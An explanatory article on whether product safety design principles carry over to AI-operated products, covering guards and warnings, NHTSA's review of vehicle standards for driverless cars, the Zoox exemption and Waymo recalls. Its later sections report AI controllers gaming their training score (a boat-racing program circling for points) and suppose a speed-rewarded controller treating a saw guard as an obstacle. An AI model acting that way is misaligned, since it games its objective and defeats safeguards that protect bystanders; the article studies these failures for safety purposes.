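# Whether product safety design principles transfer from human-operated to AI-operated products

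## What do product safety rules assume about the person at the controls?

Product safety design aims to keep products from injuring the people who use them or stand near them. Its rules come from laws, technical standards and manufacturers' working habits. Engineers wrote most of them for machines with a person at the controls, who could read a warning, smell burning and pull the plug. AI systems now drive taxis, steer robots and carry out software tasks for their users. In an AI-operated product, an AI system decides the moment-to-moment operation, with or without a person supervising, and "operator" means whoever or whatever works the controls. Whether an older rule still protects people around such a product depends on how much of its protection came from the human operator.

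In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface, a sharp edge or a heavy load. When someone comes within its reach, that creates a hazardous situation, which may or may not lead to harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes this chain from ISO 12100, the international standard on the general principles of machine safety, and applies it to robots that language models control. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. No product has zero risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes engineers as trying to push risk below the level that society tolerates in a given setting, a level that differs between an airliner and the same aircraft in military use.

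### The order of protection, on a table saw

Product safety rules set an order for dealing with hazards. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers must first eliminate the hazard or, if they cannot, minimise the risk by design. They must then add protective measures against what they could not eliminate. The last step is to inform users about the remaining risk and any training or protective equipment it calls for. Engineers call this order the hierarchy of protective measures. A safeguard is any feature, limit, warning or procedure meant to reduce the product's risk, at any step.

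The more a measure depends on how people behave, the lower it ranks in this order. An older edition of ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2003), explains that measures inherent in the machine are likely to stay effective, whereas even good guards may fail or people may defeat them, and users may not follow the information they get.

A table saw shows the ranking at work. Its blade sticks up through a flat table, and the operator pushes a board into it by hand. Blade injuries led to roughly 30,000 emergency-department visits a year between 2010 and 2021, according to figures in the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). In 2017 almost all of the injuries were to fingers, and about one in ten was an amputation. Designers cannot eliminate the blade, because the saw needs it to cut,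 but they can remove some of the hazard. A riving knife, a curved plate behind the blade, stops the two halves of the board from closing on the blade and wrenching the board out of the operator's control. Next comes the blade guard, a barrier over the exposed teeth, followed by the warning label and the manual.

The American voluntary standard has required an improved, modular guard since January 2010, but the Commission's staff found no discernible change through 2021 in either total injuries or injuries per saw in use. The toolmakers' trade group analysed 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015. About a third involved saws with the modular guard, and more than half of those users had taken it off before they were hurt. People remove guards to see the cut better or to make cuts the guard obstructs. However, the trend figures don't account for changes in how people use their saws, and a study of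 the 2017 injuries suggested that the new guards might lower the risk somewhat. Even so, the guard works only while it is on the saw, and the operator decides whether to keep it on.

Some saws have a safety device that requires no such decision. The blade carries a small electrical charge, and touching it triggers a brake because skin conducts electricity and wood does not, according to an NPR report on LAist. When the Commission's staff pushed a probe representing a finger into the blade at one metre per second, two makes of saw stopped after cutting less than 3 millimetres deep. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2025) has since withdrawn its proposal to require this level of protection on all table saws.

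### Interlocks, misuse and faults

An interlock connects a guard to the machine's controls so that the dangerous part cannot start until the guard is closed, and stops if the guard is opened. Where someone could reach in before the part stops moving, the Machinery Regulation also requires a lock that keeps the guard shut until the danger has passed. Interlocks must also be fail-safe. If a component breaks or is missing, the machine stops or does not start, so a broken switch interrupts work rather than injuring someone.

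Manufacturers must also design for people who ignore the instructions, for example by taking a guard off to see better. The legal term is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the regulation ties it to "readily predictable human behaviour". Manufacturers can foresee such misuse from long experience. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the usual evidence as past use of the same type of product, accident investigations and human behaviour. For a new AI operator, there is little evidence from past use or accident investigations, and the evidence on human behaviour describes a different kind of operator.

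Functional safety is protection against harm from faults in a product's control system. It matters wherever a circuit or program, rather than a fixed barrier, protects a person from a hazard. Engineers grade the required reliability of such a safety function by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights at an intersection might need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4. Higher levels involve more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation. The car industry has its own version, ASIL, which runs from A to D. Engineers set it according to the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to it, and controllability, which is how likely the driver is to avoid the harm by reacting in time. The required reliability of a car's electronics therefore depends partly on how well the driver is expected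 to react.

### The work left to the operator

The Machinery Regulation defines an operator as "the person or persons" who install, run, adjust, clean, repair or move the machine, and many of its requirements concern that person's physical and mental abilities. Manufacturers must allow for differences in strength and stamina. They should avoid tasks that require long periods of concentrated monitoring, and they must not overload the operator with information. Instructions for amateurs must suit the education and acumen they can reasonably be expected to have.

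The rules specify much less about what this person contributes in return. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, identify four things the car industry has historically left to the driver: coping with surprises in an open world, enforcing the vehicle's operating limits, fitting in with other road users, and meeting legal and ethical constraints. For products in general, the person has about six jobs once warnings and faults are included.

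The most obvious assumption is that the person at the controls will understand warnings. The last step of the safety hierarchy is a warning, which only protects people if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it.

Another of the operator's jobs is to notice hazards that nobody foresaw and that the risk assessment therefore leaves out. A woodworker who spots a nail in the board stops the saw, even if the manual never mentions nails. Koopman and Widen suspect that hazards on public roads are heavy-tailed, meaning there are very many kinds and each is very rare. If they are right, no list of hazards drawn up before a product goes on sale can be complete, and whoever operates the product will encounter the ones left out.

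Some products also need a person to take over after a fault. Stopping is nearly always the right response for a saw. But a car in the fast lane or an aircraft in flight cannot simply cut its power, so designers have relied on a person to bring it to a safe state.

People keep a product to its intended use and place without thinking, so this part of the operator's role is easy to overlook. Manufacturers often argue for safety in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument covers nothing outside that environment, and traditionally a person has kept the product inside it, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) argues that without that person, the safety case is incomplete until it settles who or what prevents misuse and who or what copes when the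 product leaves its environment.

The two remaining jobs are legal. Operators obey the law, even when a risk calculation might not support doing so. Koopman and Widen cite a US recall of a driving-automation system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They argue that people would probably still see an unreasonable risk in a machine designed to break traffic law, even if a study showed that rolling through stop signs prevented rear-end collisions. Operators also answer for negligence, which gives them a reason to take care and gives people they injure someone to hold responsible. A computer can't answer for negligence because, as Koopman points out in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, it is not a legal person and has no established duty of care to others on the road.

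Factories have run machines without attendants for decades under much the same rules, and the Machinery Regulation provides for this. A machine in automatic mode may start without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazardous situation, and an unsupervised machine whose faults could endanger people must give a sound or light signal. But unattended machines mostly do one fixed task, often behind a fence. Their designers prevented surprises by keeping the surroundings simple, so most of the six jobs seldom came up, whereas on a street or in a kitchen they come up all day.

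People usually remain involved when AI operates a machine. Koopman counts six roles they still fill: operating the machine, supervising it, making decisions when it requests them, responding to incidents, standing by, and maintaining the equipment. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat may have a remote worker judging the colour of a traffic light. The practical question for each of the operator's old jobs is therefore who or what does it now, and whether that person or system is able to do it.

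### From thermostats to learned controllers

Automation is much older than AI. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off, and an engineer can describe its entire behaviour in one line. A conventional autopilot is far more complicated, but engineers still chose the equations that turn errors in height, speed and heading into movements of the control surfaces, and they can check its behaviour against a written specification.

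A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?*, from KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety in standards, defines machine learning as computers learning a task from data, without explicit programming and without rules that people can follow. A learned controller and an autopilot can do the same job in a machine. Each computes an action *a* from the state *s* that the sensors report, so that *a* = π(*s*). With the autopilot, engineers write the function π themselves. With a learned controller, they write a scoring rule, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside π, often millions or billions of them, until the score on the training data is good. In reinforcement learning, the score is the total reward that the controller collects by trial and error, and the National Academies describe the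 result as a policy or control law.

Engineers know precisely what they rewarded in training, but they know much less precisely what the model learned. The National Academies warn that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs its training data doesn't cover, and current methods have difficulty recognising those inputs. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations in training and those in use. A learned model also has no line-by-line specification to test against, so it is awkward to certify under standards for ordinary safety software.

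Learned control has also moved from narrow skills to whole tasks. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces robot safety through three stages. Engineers worried first about faults, then about the force with which a robot may touch a person, and now about behaviour, because end-to-end models that connect vision, language and action have begun to direct what robots do at a high level. A robot of this kind may receive a sentence and work out its own path, rather than repeat a programmed one as older industrial robots did.

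Some learned controllers also keep changing after sale. In 2020 the European Commission warned that the manufacturer's risk assessment may then no longer describe the product. To address this, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. It also prohibits the control system from causing the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. Much of the AI in products is simpler than this. The Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services' *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021), which the British product safety office commissioned, concluded that existing rules were sufficient for many of the AI consumer products then on sale and that the difficulties lay with more complex systems. The study is five years old and did not cover vehicles.

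### Two changes that arrive together

A robotaxi has no human driver, and the system that replaced the driver learned at least part of the job from data. Discussions of AI safety often conflate these two differences from an ordinary taxi, although either can occur alone. A driverless metro train may run entirely on rules that engineers wrote, and a car with a trained lane-keeping system can still have an attentive driver.

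The two changes call for different repairs. A notice in the cab of the metro train is useless because nobody sits there to read it. Better training data would not help, since nothing in the train was trained, so the reader's job has to be given to someone or something else. Koopman and Widen give the example of a vision system whose training included too few people in yellow clothing, and which might therefore fail to recognise a construction worker dressed in yellow. An attentive driver may catch the error, but the weakness exists with or without a driver. Because it came from training, the repair is to change the data or the tests, or to limit what the controller may do.

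Many hazards are the same whether a person or an AI operates the product. A blade can still cut a bystander's hand, wires can still overheat, and bolts can still work loose.

### A test for transfer

A safeguard transfers if it removes about the same share of risk under an AI operator as under a human one. That share is 1 − *R*₁/*R*₀, where *R*₀ is the risk without the safeguard and *R*₁ is the risk with it. Suppose a guard prevents 60 of every 100 injuries when people run a saw. If it also prevents about 60 percent of injuries when an AI system runs the saw, the guard transfers, even if the AI-run saw injures fewer people to begin with. If nobody can come near the machine, the risk of injury is zero with or without the guard, so the share is undefined and the guard is unnecessary, but it hasn't failed.

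Manufacturers will rarely have such figures for a new AI operator before the product has been in use for some time. Until then, they have to reason from how each safeguard works. A safeguard may depend on certain properties of the operator, such as a body, a fear of injury, the ability to read or a human reaction time. If it depends on no such property, it should carry over to an AI operator. Otherwise, transfer depends on whether the AI system has the property or something else can stand in for it. Sometimes the AI system exceeds a person in that property, as a computer may in reaction time. The weakness of this reasoning is that designers can misjudge how a safeguard works. For example, the saw guard seemed to need only a rigid cover, but in workshops it also needed an operator willing to leave it on.

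That guard is the easy case for transfer, because it protects anyone near the blade, not only the operator. If a robot arm feeds the saw, the guard still protects people who walk past or clear the offcuts, as long as it stays in place. A robot whose cameras show the cut clearly enough has no reason to remove the guard for a better view. But a controller trained with rewards for speed could treat the guard as an obstacle, and it would lack the fear of the blade that a person keeps after taking the guard off.

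A warning label depends much more on its reader, who has to see it, understand it and act differently because of it. A picture of a severed finger works mainly on readers who could suffer that injury. An AI system with a camera and a language model may well be able to read the label, but that doesn't establish that the warning will change what the machine does. It is more dependable for an engineer to read the warning during design and turn it into a limit in the software. If the label forbids boards below a certain length, for example, the controller does not feed them. The label remains as effective as it was for people nearby.

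The two-hand control, common on presses, depends on the operator's body more than either. A press closes a die on sheet metal with enough force to crush a hand. The operator must hold down two buttons, set too far apart for one hand, the whole time the press is closing, and so cannot have a hand in the die. This works only if the operator has exactly two hands and those are the hands at risk. An AI system can close the press by sending two signals, which carry no information about where anyone's hands are. The control would then work as designed but fail to protect a maintenance worker reaching into the die. Even before AI, the buttons didn't protect a helper on the far side of the press, but a human operator could see the helper and wait. A sensor that detects any person in the danger zone can fill that gap.

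## Which car safety requirements still apply without a human driver?

New cars sold in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), dozens of rules covering features from roof strength to lamps. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, has commissioned a line-by-line check of which requirements assume a human driver. This is probably the most thorough check yet of whether a set of product rules transfers from human-operated to AI-operated products.

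The 1966 law behind the standards requires NHTSA to set minimum levels of performance and leave the design to manufacturers. In principle, a performance requirement should apply whoever is driving, but NHTSA acknowledged in a December 2025 notice that it wrote its standards assuming that a person would be driving. Some standards mention the driver explicitly. Others describe a test that someone carries out with a steering wheel and pedals, so a manufacturer cannot run the test on a vehicle that has neither, however well the vehicle would perform.

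### How the review worked

For a preliminary report in March 2016, researchers at the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center scanned the safety standards for explicit or implicit references to a human driver. They also looked for difficulties the standards would pose for a wide range of automated vehicle concepts, according to NHTSA's outline of the project. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute started the longer study in September 2017, and the study's fourth and final volume appeared in December 2025.

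Blanco, Chaka and colleagues (2020) established the approach in the first volume of *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*. They read each standard together with the procedure government testers use to check compliance. They considered several concept vehicles, from a first-generation driverless car to one they labelled revolutionary, and allowed for vehicles that can travel in either direction. Where a requirement depended on a driver, they looked for "technical translations", alternative wordings or test methods that would keep the same level of safety. They also explained why a requirement might be hard to translate, and asked industry and safety experts to review the results.

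NHTSA (2018) looked for barriers in the standards, meaning unnecessary or unintended obstacles that might complicate or prevent the testing and certification of unconventional vehicles. It focused on vehicles that give a person no means of driving them. This question is narrower than whether safety design principles transfer to vehicles without a human driver. A manufacturer may find it easy to certify that a vehicle meets a requirement even if that requirement protects people less without a driver, and the review did not set out to measure injuries. A search of existing standards also cannot identify requirements that nobody has written.

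NHTSA puts the total at 81 standards, in volumes of 12, 18, 28 and 23. Some standards are counted more than once because the later volumes cover brakes, stability control and seating again. Without the repeats, the published lists contain 63 numbered standards and one general part of the regulations. These apply to motorcycles, school buses and platform lifts as well as cars.

Some requirements lose their purpose when nobody can drive from inside the vehicle. Others apply unchanged, and others keep their purpose but need a new test method. A fourth group is missing from the rules because licensed drivers used to provide what those requirements would cover.

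### Requirements that lose their purpose

The clearest example is FMVSS 102, which requires a display, in the driver's view, of the gear positions and the one selected. The display makes drivers less likely to shift into the wrong gear or forget which one they are in, mistakes that can send a car in an unexpected direction. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposed dropping the requirement for vehicles without manual driving controls. In these vehicles, gears are shifted by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task for a sustained period. The ADS already stores the gear position. NHTSA added that the display has no inherent safety benefit for passengers or people nearby because it does not show what the vehicle will do next.

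The proposal would leave the other parts of FMVSS 102, such as the starter interlock, unchanged. Vehicles with controls that an occupant could use for sustained driving would still have to meet every existing requirement, even when nobody is using the controls. This makes sense because a person who takes the wheel of a converted robotaxi can make the same gear mistakes as any other driver. NHTSA gave no figures for costs or benefits. It expected that without the change, manufacturers would apply for exemptions rather than fit a display nobody needs.

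The agency also asked the public for safety effects it might have overlooked. One possible effect is that, without a gear display, fire crews and tow-truck drivers may find it harder to tell whether a stopped vehicle is in park. They could lean in and read the old display, although it wasn't designed for them. The proposal would still let manufacturers fit a display, and helping rescue crews would be a good reason to do so.

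FMVSS 203 and 204 limit the injuries that a steering column can cause the driver in a crash. They clearly do not apply to a vehicle without a steering column, because there is nothing to test.

FMVSS 103 and 104 cover windscreen defrosting, washing and wiping. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, lists both among the standards for which the agency has proposed exceptions. A passenger does not need a clear view of the road, but an ADS does, and mud or ice on a camera can block its view much as frost on the windscreen blocks a person's. An exception from the windscreen standards does not address this problem, so a requirement to keep sensors clean, or to stop safely when they are dirty, has to come from somewhere else, most naturally from a test of how the vehicle drives.

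### Requirements that carry over

A seat belt restrains a passenger the same way with or without a human driver. In 2022, NHTSA finished updating 13 standards on crashworthiness, or how well a vehicle protects people in a crash. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) must provide the same high levels of occupant protection as current passenger vehicles. The rule excludes vehicles designed never to carry people, because they have no occupants to protect.

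Even these requirements had to be reworded, because the old standards treated the driver and the front passenger differently. Lee and Blanco, in their slides *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems*, describe the solution for conventional seating. If a vehicle has no manual controls, the requirements for the right-hand front passenger also apply, mirrored, to the person on the left, so protection no longer depends on what the person in the seat is doing.

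That works well as long as the seats face forward. Once nobody has to watch the road, designers can turn the seats around, and a passenger who sits sideways or backwards takes the force of a frontal crash on a different part of the body. The last volume of the review therefore re-examined nine standards, including those on head restraints, belt anchorages and side impacts, for problems with unconventional seating. Passengers should get the same protection in any seat, but the existing crash tests may no longer show whether they do.

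### Requirements that need a new test

The brake standard, FMVSS 135, requires a hand- or foot-operated control so that a driver can apply the brakes. This requirement has no purpose in a vehicle that no person will ever drive, and in June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop it for such vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, these vehicles must still stop within the same distances, which manufacturers would demonstrate through alternative tests. The testing company TÜV Rheinland describes the stopping distances as the standard's primary safety purpose in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*.

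In an ordinary brake test, a driver presses the pedal, so testers need another way to command the brakes when there is no driver. Stowe, Kizyma and colleagues (2025) describe trying several in the last volume of *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*. In one series, they ran the brake test first under program control and then under human control, with the brakes working normally, with a fault in the primary brakes, and with the engine off. One of the driverless vehicles they tested had an interface that allowed human control.

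Any such method is limited because a command from a test program may take a different route through the vehicle's software from a command that the ADS gives in traffic. If so, the test shows that the brakes are strong enough, but not whether the ADS can use their full strength.

The requirement for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from spinning, is harder to adapt to vehicles without a steering wheel. In the FMVSS 126 test, the steering swings sharply one way, then the other, and pauses before returning to the centre. Testers scale this manoeuvre to each car by finding the steering-wheel angle that produces a sideways acceleration 0.3 times that of gravity, then using multiples of that angle. A vehicle without a steering wheel has no such angle, so the Virginia Tech team tried three substitutes: the angle of the road wheels without load, the average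 angle of the two road wheels, and the distance that the steering rack moves. For each substitute, the team compared how fast the car rotated with how fast it rotated at the equivalent steering-wheel angle. If the two rates match, the new test is as severe as the old one, and the same pass mark can apply to both kinds of vehicle.

Some requirements need only a few words changed to apply to driverless cars. FMVSS 110 requires a placard with tyre and loading information on the driver's side of the car. Whoever inflates the tyres still needs this information, but a driverless vehicle may not have a driver's side, so NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would put the placard on the left side.

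None of these proposals was final by early September 2026, when *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) still listed them as proposed or ongoing. In July the agency announced that it also intended to change the standards for controls and displays, lamps, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels. Unlike the other changes, the plan for lamps, under FMVSS 108, would add an option by allowing manufacturers to fit cyan lamps, which could show people outside the vehicle that an ADS is driving. This could help pedestrians, who often look at the driver before they step into the road and can learn little from an empty seat.

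### The competence that a licence used to guarantee

The brake standard shows most clearly what the rulebook lacks. The distance that a car covers between the appearance of a hazard and a full stop is roughly

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the time before the brakes come on and *a* is the deceleration. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 14 metres to stop once the brakes are on. Each second of delay adds another 14 metres. FMVSS 135 tests the second term of the formula. The first term depends on seeing the hazard, understanding it and deciding to brake, and a vehicle could pass every stopping test without ever braking for a child.

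Vehicle standards could ignore the driver's competence because the states tested it. As Fischer explains, the federal government regulates vehicles and their equipment, while the states license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law. When the driver is a piece of equipment, its competence becomes a federal responsibility, but no federal standard for it exists yet. NHTSA says its proposed brake change ensures that a vehicle can "physically stop when commanded", and that it is developing requirements for real traffic separately.

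The Office of Management and Budget's list of planned federal rules describes that separate work under the title ADS Performance Assessment. NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies", skills that an ADS must show, and to assess them through objective, practicable and repeatable tests that take account of how and where the system is meant to drive by itself. The agency also plans to choose measures that predict safety outcomes and track them afterwards. In September 2026 it was still preparing an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency has proposed any rule, so a binding requirement is several steps away.

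The agency has also withdrawn AV STEP, a voluntary programme it proposed in January 2025 that could have filled part of the gap sooner. Participating companies would have submitted their automated vehicles and safety processes for review and reported to the agency on how the vehicles performed.

Objective tests can measure driving skills, at least one at a time. A 2024 federal rule will require new cars to brake automatically for obstacles, at speeds of up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 for a pedestrian (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Testing this requires a track, a dummy and a stopwatch. Driving as a whole is much harder to test, because most of the skill is in handling situations that no one listed in advance.

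A human driving test is short and has the same limitation, but examiners can accept this because the learner has years of other experience. Someone who stops for one pedestrian in daylight will almost certainly recognise another at dusk, in a costume or on crutches. That inference is much weaker for a learned controller. A pass shows that the system handled the tested cases but is weaker evidence about similar ones, especially if the developer knew the test in advance and trained for it. NHTSA needs a test of driving competence because the car has no human driver, but it can't simply copy the test that people take because the controller is a trained system.

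### The exemption for Zoox

While the rulemaking continues, a manufacturer can apply for a temporary exemption. Amazon's Zoox makes a robotaxi with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards between 31 July 2026 and 31 July 2028. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. The exemption allows Zoox to charge for rides once it has state and local approval.

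Most of the eight standards cover features that serve a driver, such as defrosting, wiping, rear visibility and brake controls. Two others, FMVSS 201 and 208, protect occupants in a crash, so they seem to belong with the requirements that carry over. The exemption covers only portions of each standard, and for these two it probably has little to do with crash protection, because the changes NHTSA plans to make to them for all such vehicles concern sun visors and warning labels.

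Legally, NHTSA had to find that complying with the requirements would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, told Carrier Management (2026) that the Zoox vehicle's systems exceed the equivalent performance requirements, but that the agency still wanted to be sure the ADS would "operate appropriately". Comparing the vehicle with a compliant car settles the question about its systems but can't settle the one about the ADS, because a compliant car has no driving ability of its own.

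NHTSA dealt with the second matter by attaching conditions to Zoox's exemption. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, its remote operators must be in the United States, and it cannot sell the vehicles to the public. The agency will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as the technology matures, and it can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. In Zoox's case, the agency supervises the vehicles in use instead of requiring a driving test beforehand.

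### Should the barriers go first?

Morrison argues for removing barriers now because, if no human will ever drive a vehicle, "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" (quoted in Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel*, 2026). The agency argues that such requirements obstruct new designs without improving safety. It keeps requirements that matter for safety, such as stopping distances, and can still investigate defects and oversee recalls. Fischer notes that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may count as evidence of a defect.

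Safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before companies deploy autonomous vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an industry standards group, to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, responded that the consortium must not replace binding federal requirements set through normal rulemaking, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026).

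The agency has the stronger argument on the individual requirements. A gear display that nobody reads does not make a robotaxi drive any better. The old requirements don't keep poor automated drivers off the road either. Waymo, the industry leader, already runs driverless taxis in several cities using cars that still have steering wheels. The requirements hold back unusual vehicle designs, but whether a design is unusual does not determine how well the vehicle drives.

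The critics have a stronger argument that removing the barriers would also remove NHTSA's opportunity to set conditions in advance. Because the Zoox vehicle did not comply with the standards, the company had to ask for an exemption, and the agency could attach conditions on reporting and on where and how the vehicle operates. NHTSA expects that once it has changed the standards, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". Manufacturers would then certify such vehicles themselves, as they do ordinary cars. The agency would still have its powers over defects, but those mostly apply after something has gone wrong on the road.

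This matters only if NHTSA removes the barriers before a test of competence is ready, which looks likely. The agency wants the gear-display change to take effect as soon as it is final. The consortium's three years end in about the middle of 2029, a year after the Zoox exemption expires, and its results would then have to go through rulemaking. Until a performance test is ready, NHTSA could close the gap by adding the Zoox conditions to the amended standards or to a separate interim rule, if the law allows it.

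The automatic braking rule gives some idea of how long that might take. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the rule's deadline from 2029 to 2031, because the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The new deadline would be seven years after the final rule, which tests a single driving skill. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay "particularly confounding", given that the government is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. The two policies concern different vehicles, though, and ordinary carmakers may well need the time.

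## What new failures does learned behaviour bring?

There is no federal test of driving competence yet, so the faults of automated drivers mostly come to light on public roads. The best public record of these faults comes from accident investigations and from recall filings, in which manufacturers must describe the defect and the repair to NHTSA. In the recent recalls of Waymo's robotaxis, no part had broken, but the cars drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing is broken, a field known as safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

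A trained controller can create such hazards in at least six ways. Finding a case that fits each one is easier than proving that training was the cause, because companies rarely disclose which parts of their driving software they trained and which they wrote by hand.

### Situations outside the training data

A good average score on the training data can hide failures in rare situations. If a car has probability *p* of meeting a certain road layout in any one mile, the probability that *N* miles of training data contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or about e⁻ᴺᵖ. For a layout that turns up once in a million miles, a million miles of data has a 37 percent chance of containing no example. Even if the layout appears once or twice, those examples barely affect the average score. But a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day will meet it every two or three days on average.

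When a learned controller meets a situation unlike its training data, known as distribution shift, it still computes an action, and nothing in the calculation forces it to slow down. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix without recognising them. The closure signs were the safeguard, and they had always relied on a driver who could work out what an unusual arrangement of signs meant. Distribution shift may explain these failures, but the filing does not establish this because it does not describe the training data.

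### Wrong labels and high confidence

A classifier sorts what the sensors detect into categories such as car, bicycle and pedestrian. It computes a score *z* for each category and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

*P*(*k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

When a classifier assigns probabilities that add up to one across its list of categories, an object that belongs in none of them still gets a label, often with high confidence. With two categories, if one score is five points higher than the other, the higher-scoring category gets a probability of 99.3 percent. That probability measures the gap between the scores, which may have little to do with how closely the object resembles anything in the training data. A safeguard that intervenes only when confidence is low would not catch these high-confidence errors.

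The best-known misclassification on a road happened on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was then more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 43 miles per hour, a speed from which a car can brake to a stop in under 30 metres. But the software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing track of where she was heading.

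Unstable labels are typical of a trained classifier, but the other problems came from ordinary engineering decisions. Uber's developers had chosen to discard the earlier positions, made no allowance for people who cross a road away from a crossing, and added a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid false alarms. The car also had two older safeguards, but Uber had switched off the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, and the person behind the wheel, whose job was to take over, was looking at her phone.

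The Tempe crash therefore shows misclassification, but not confident misclassification. The Cruise crash of October 2023 is a closer example, in which a robotaxi's software mistook a frontal collision with a pedestrian for a side impact and pulled over with her underneath the car. Public accounts of the two crashes do not establish how confident the classifiers were.

### Goals in the wrong order

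Training finds whatever behaviour scores best, which may not be what the developers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets over and over, and scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

A driving system balances several goals, such as making progress, staying out of other vehicles' way and avoiding risk. If it adds them up with weights *w*, it will move off when

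*w*₁ × (progress gained) + *w*₂ × (obstruction relieved) > *w*₃ × (risk added)

A bad weight or a bad estimate of any of the quantities can make this comparison favour the wrong action. Waymo's school bus fault was an error of this kind. Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The law requires the car to stay stopped because children may be crossing.

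The bus's flashing lights and stop arm were the safeguard, and at first they made the car slow down or stop. A human driver then stays stopped because they understand what the lights are for. In the software, the signal to stop was one of several factors, and another outweighed it.

A similar conflict probably contributed to a second set of incidents in which cars entered construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The NHTSA filing attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to failing to recognise the construction zone, or to both. Cars in the April and May incidents passed closure signs, cones and flashing lights, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

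Neither filing shows whether the priorities came from training or from an engineer. Priorities ranked by an engineer could have caused both faults, so the clearest examples of a controller exploiting its training score still come from games and simulations.

### Rules nobody wrote down

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over this, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down is a sensible response to most hazards, but here the car needed to stop. In a human-operated car, the driver's fear of drowning is a safeguard, which this empty car lacked. That fear doesn't always stop people, and so many drive into floodwater that the US National Weather Service has a long-running campaign against it called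 Turn Around Don't Drown.

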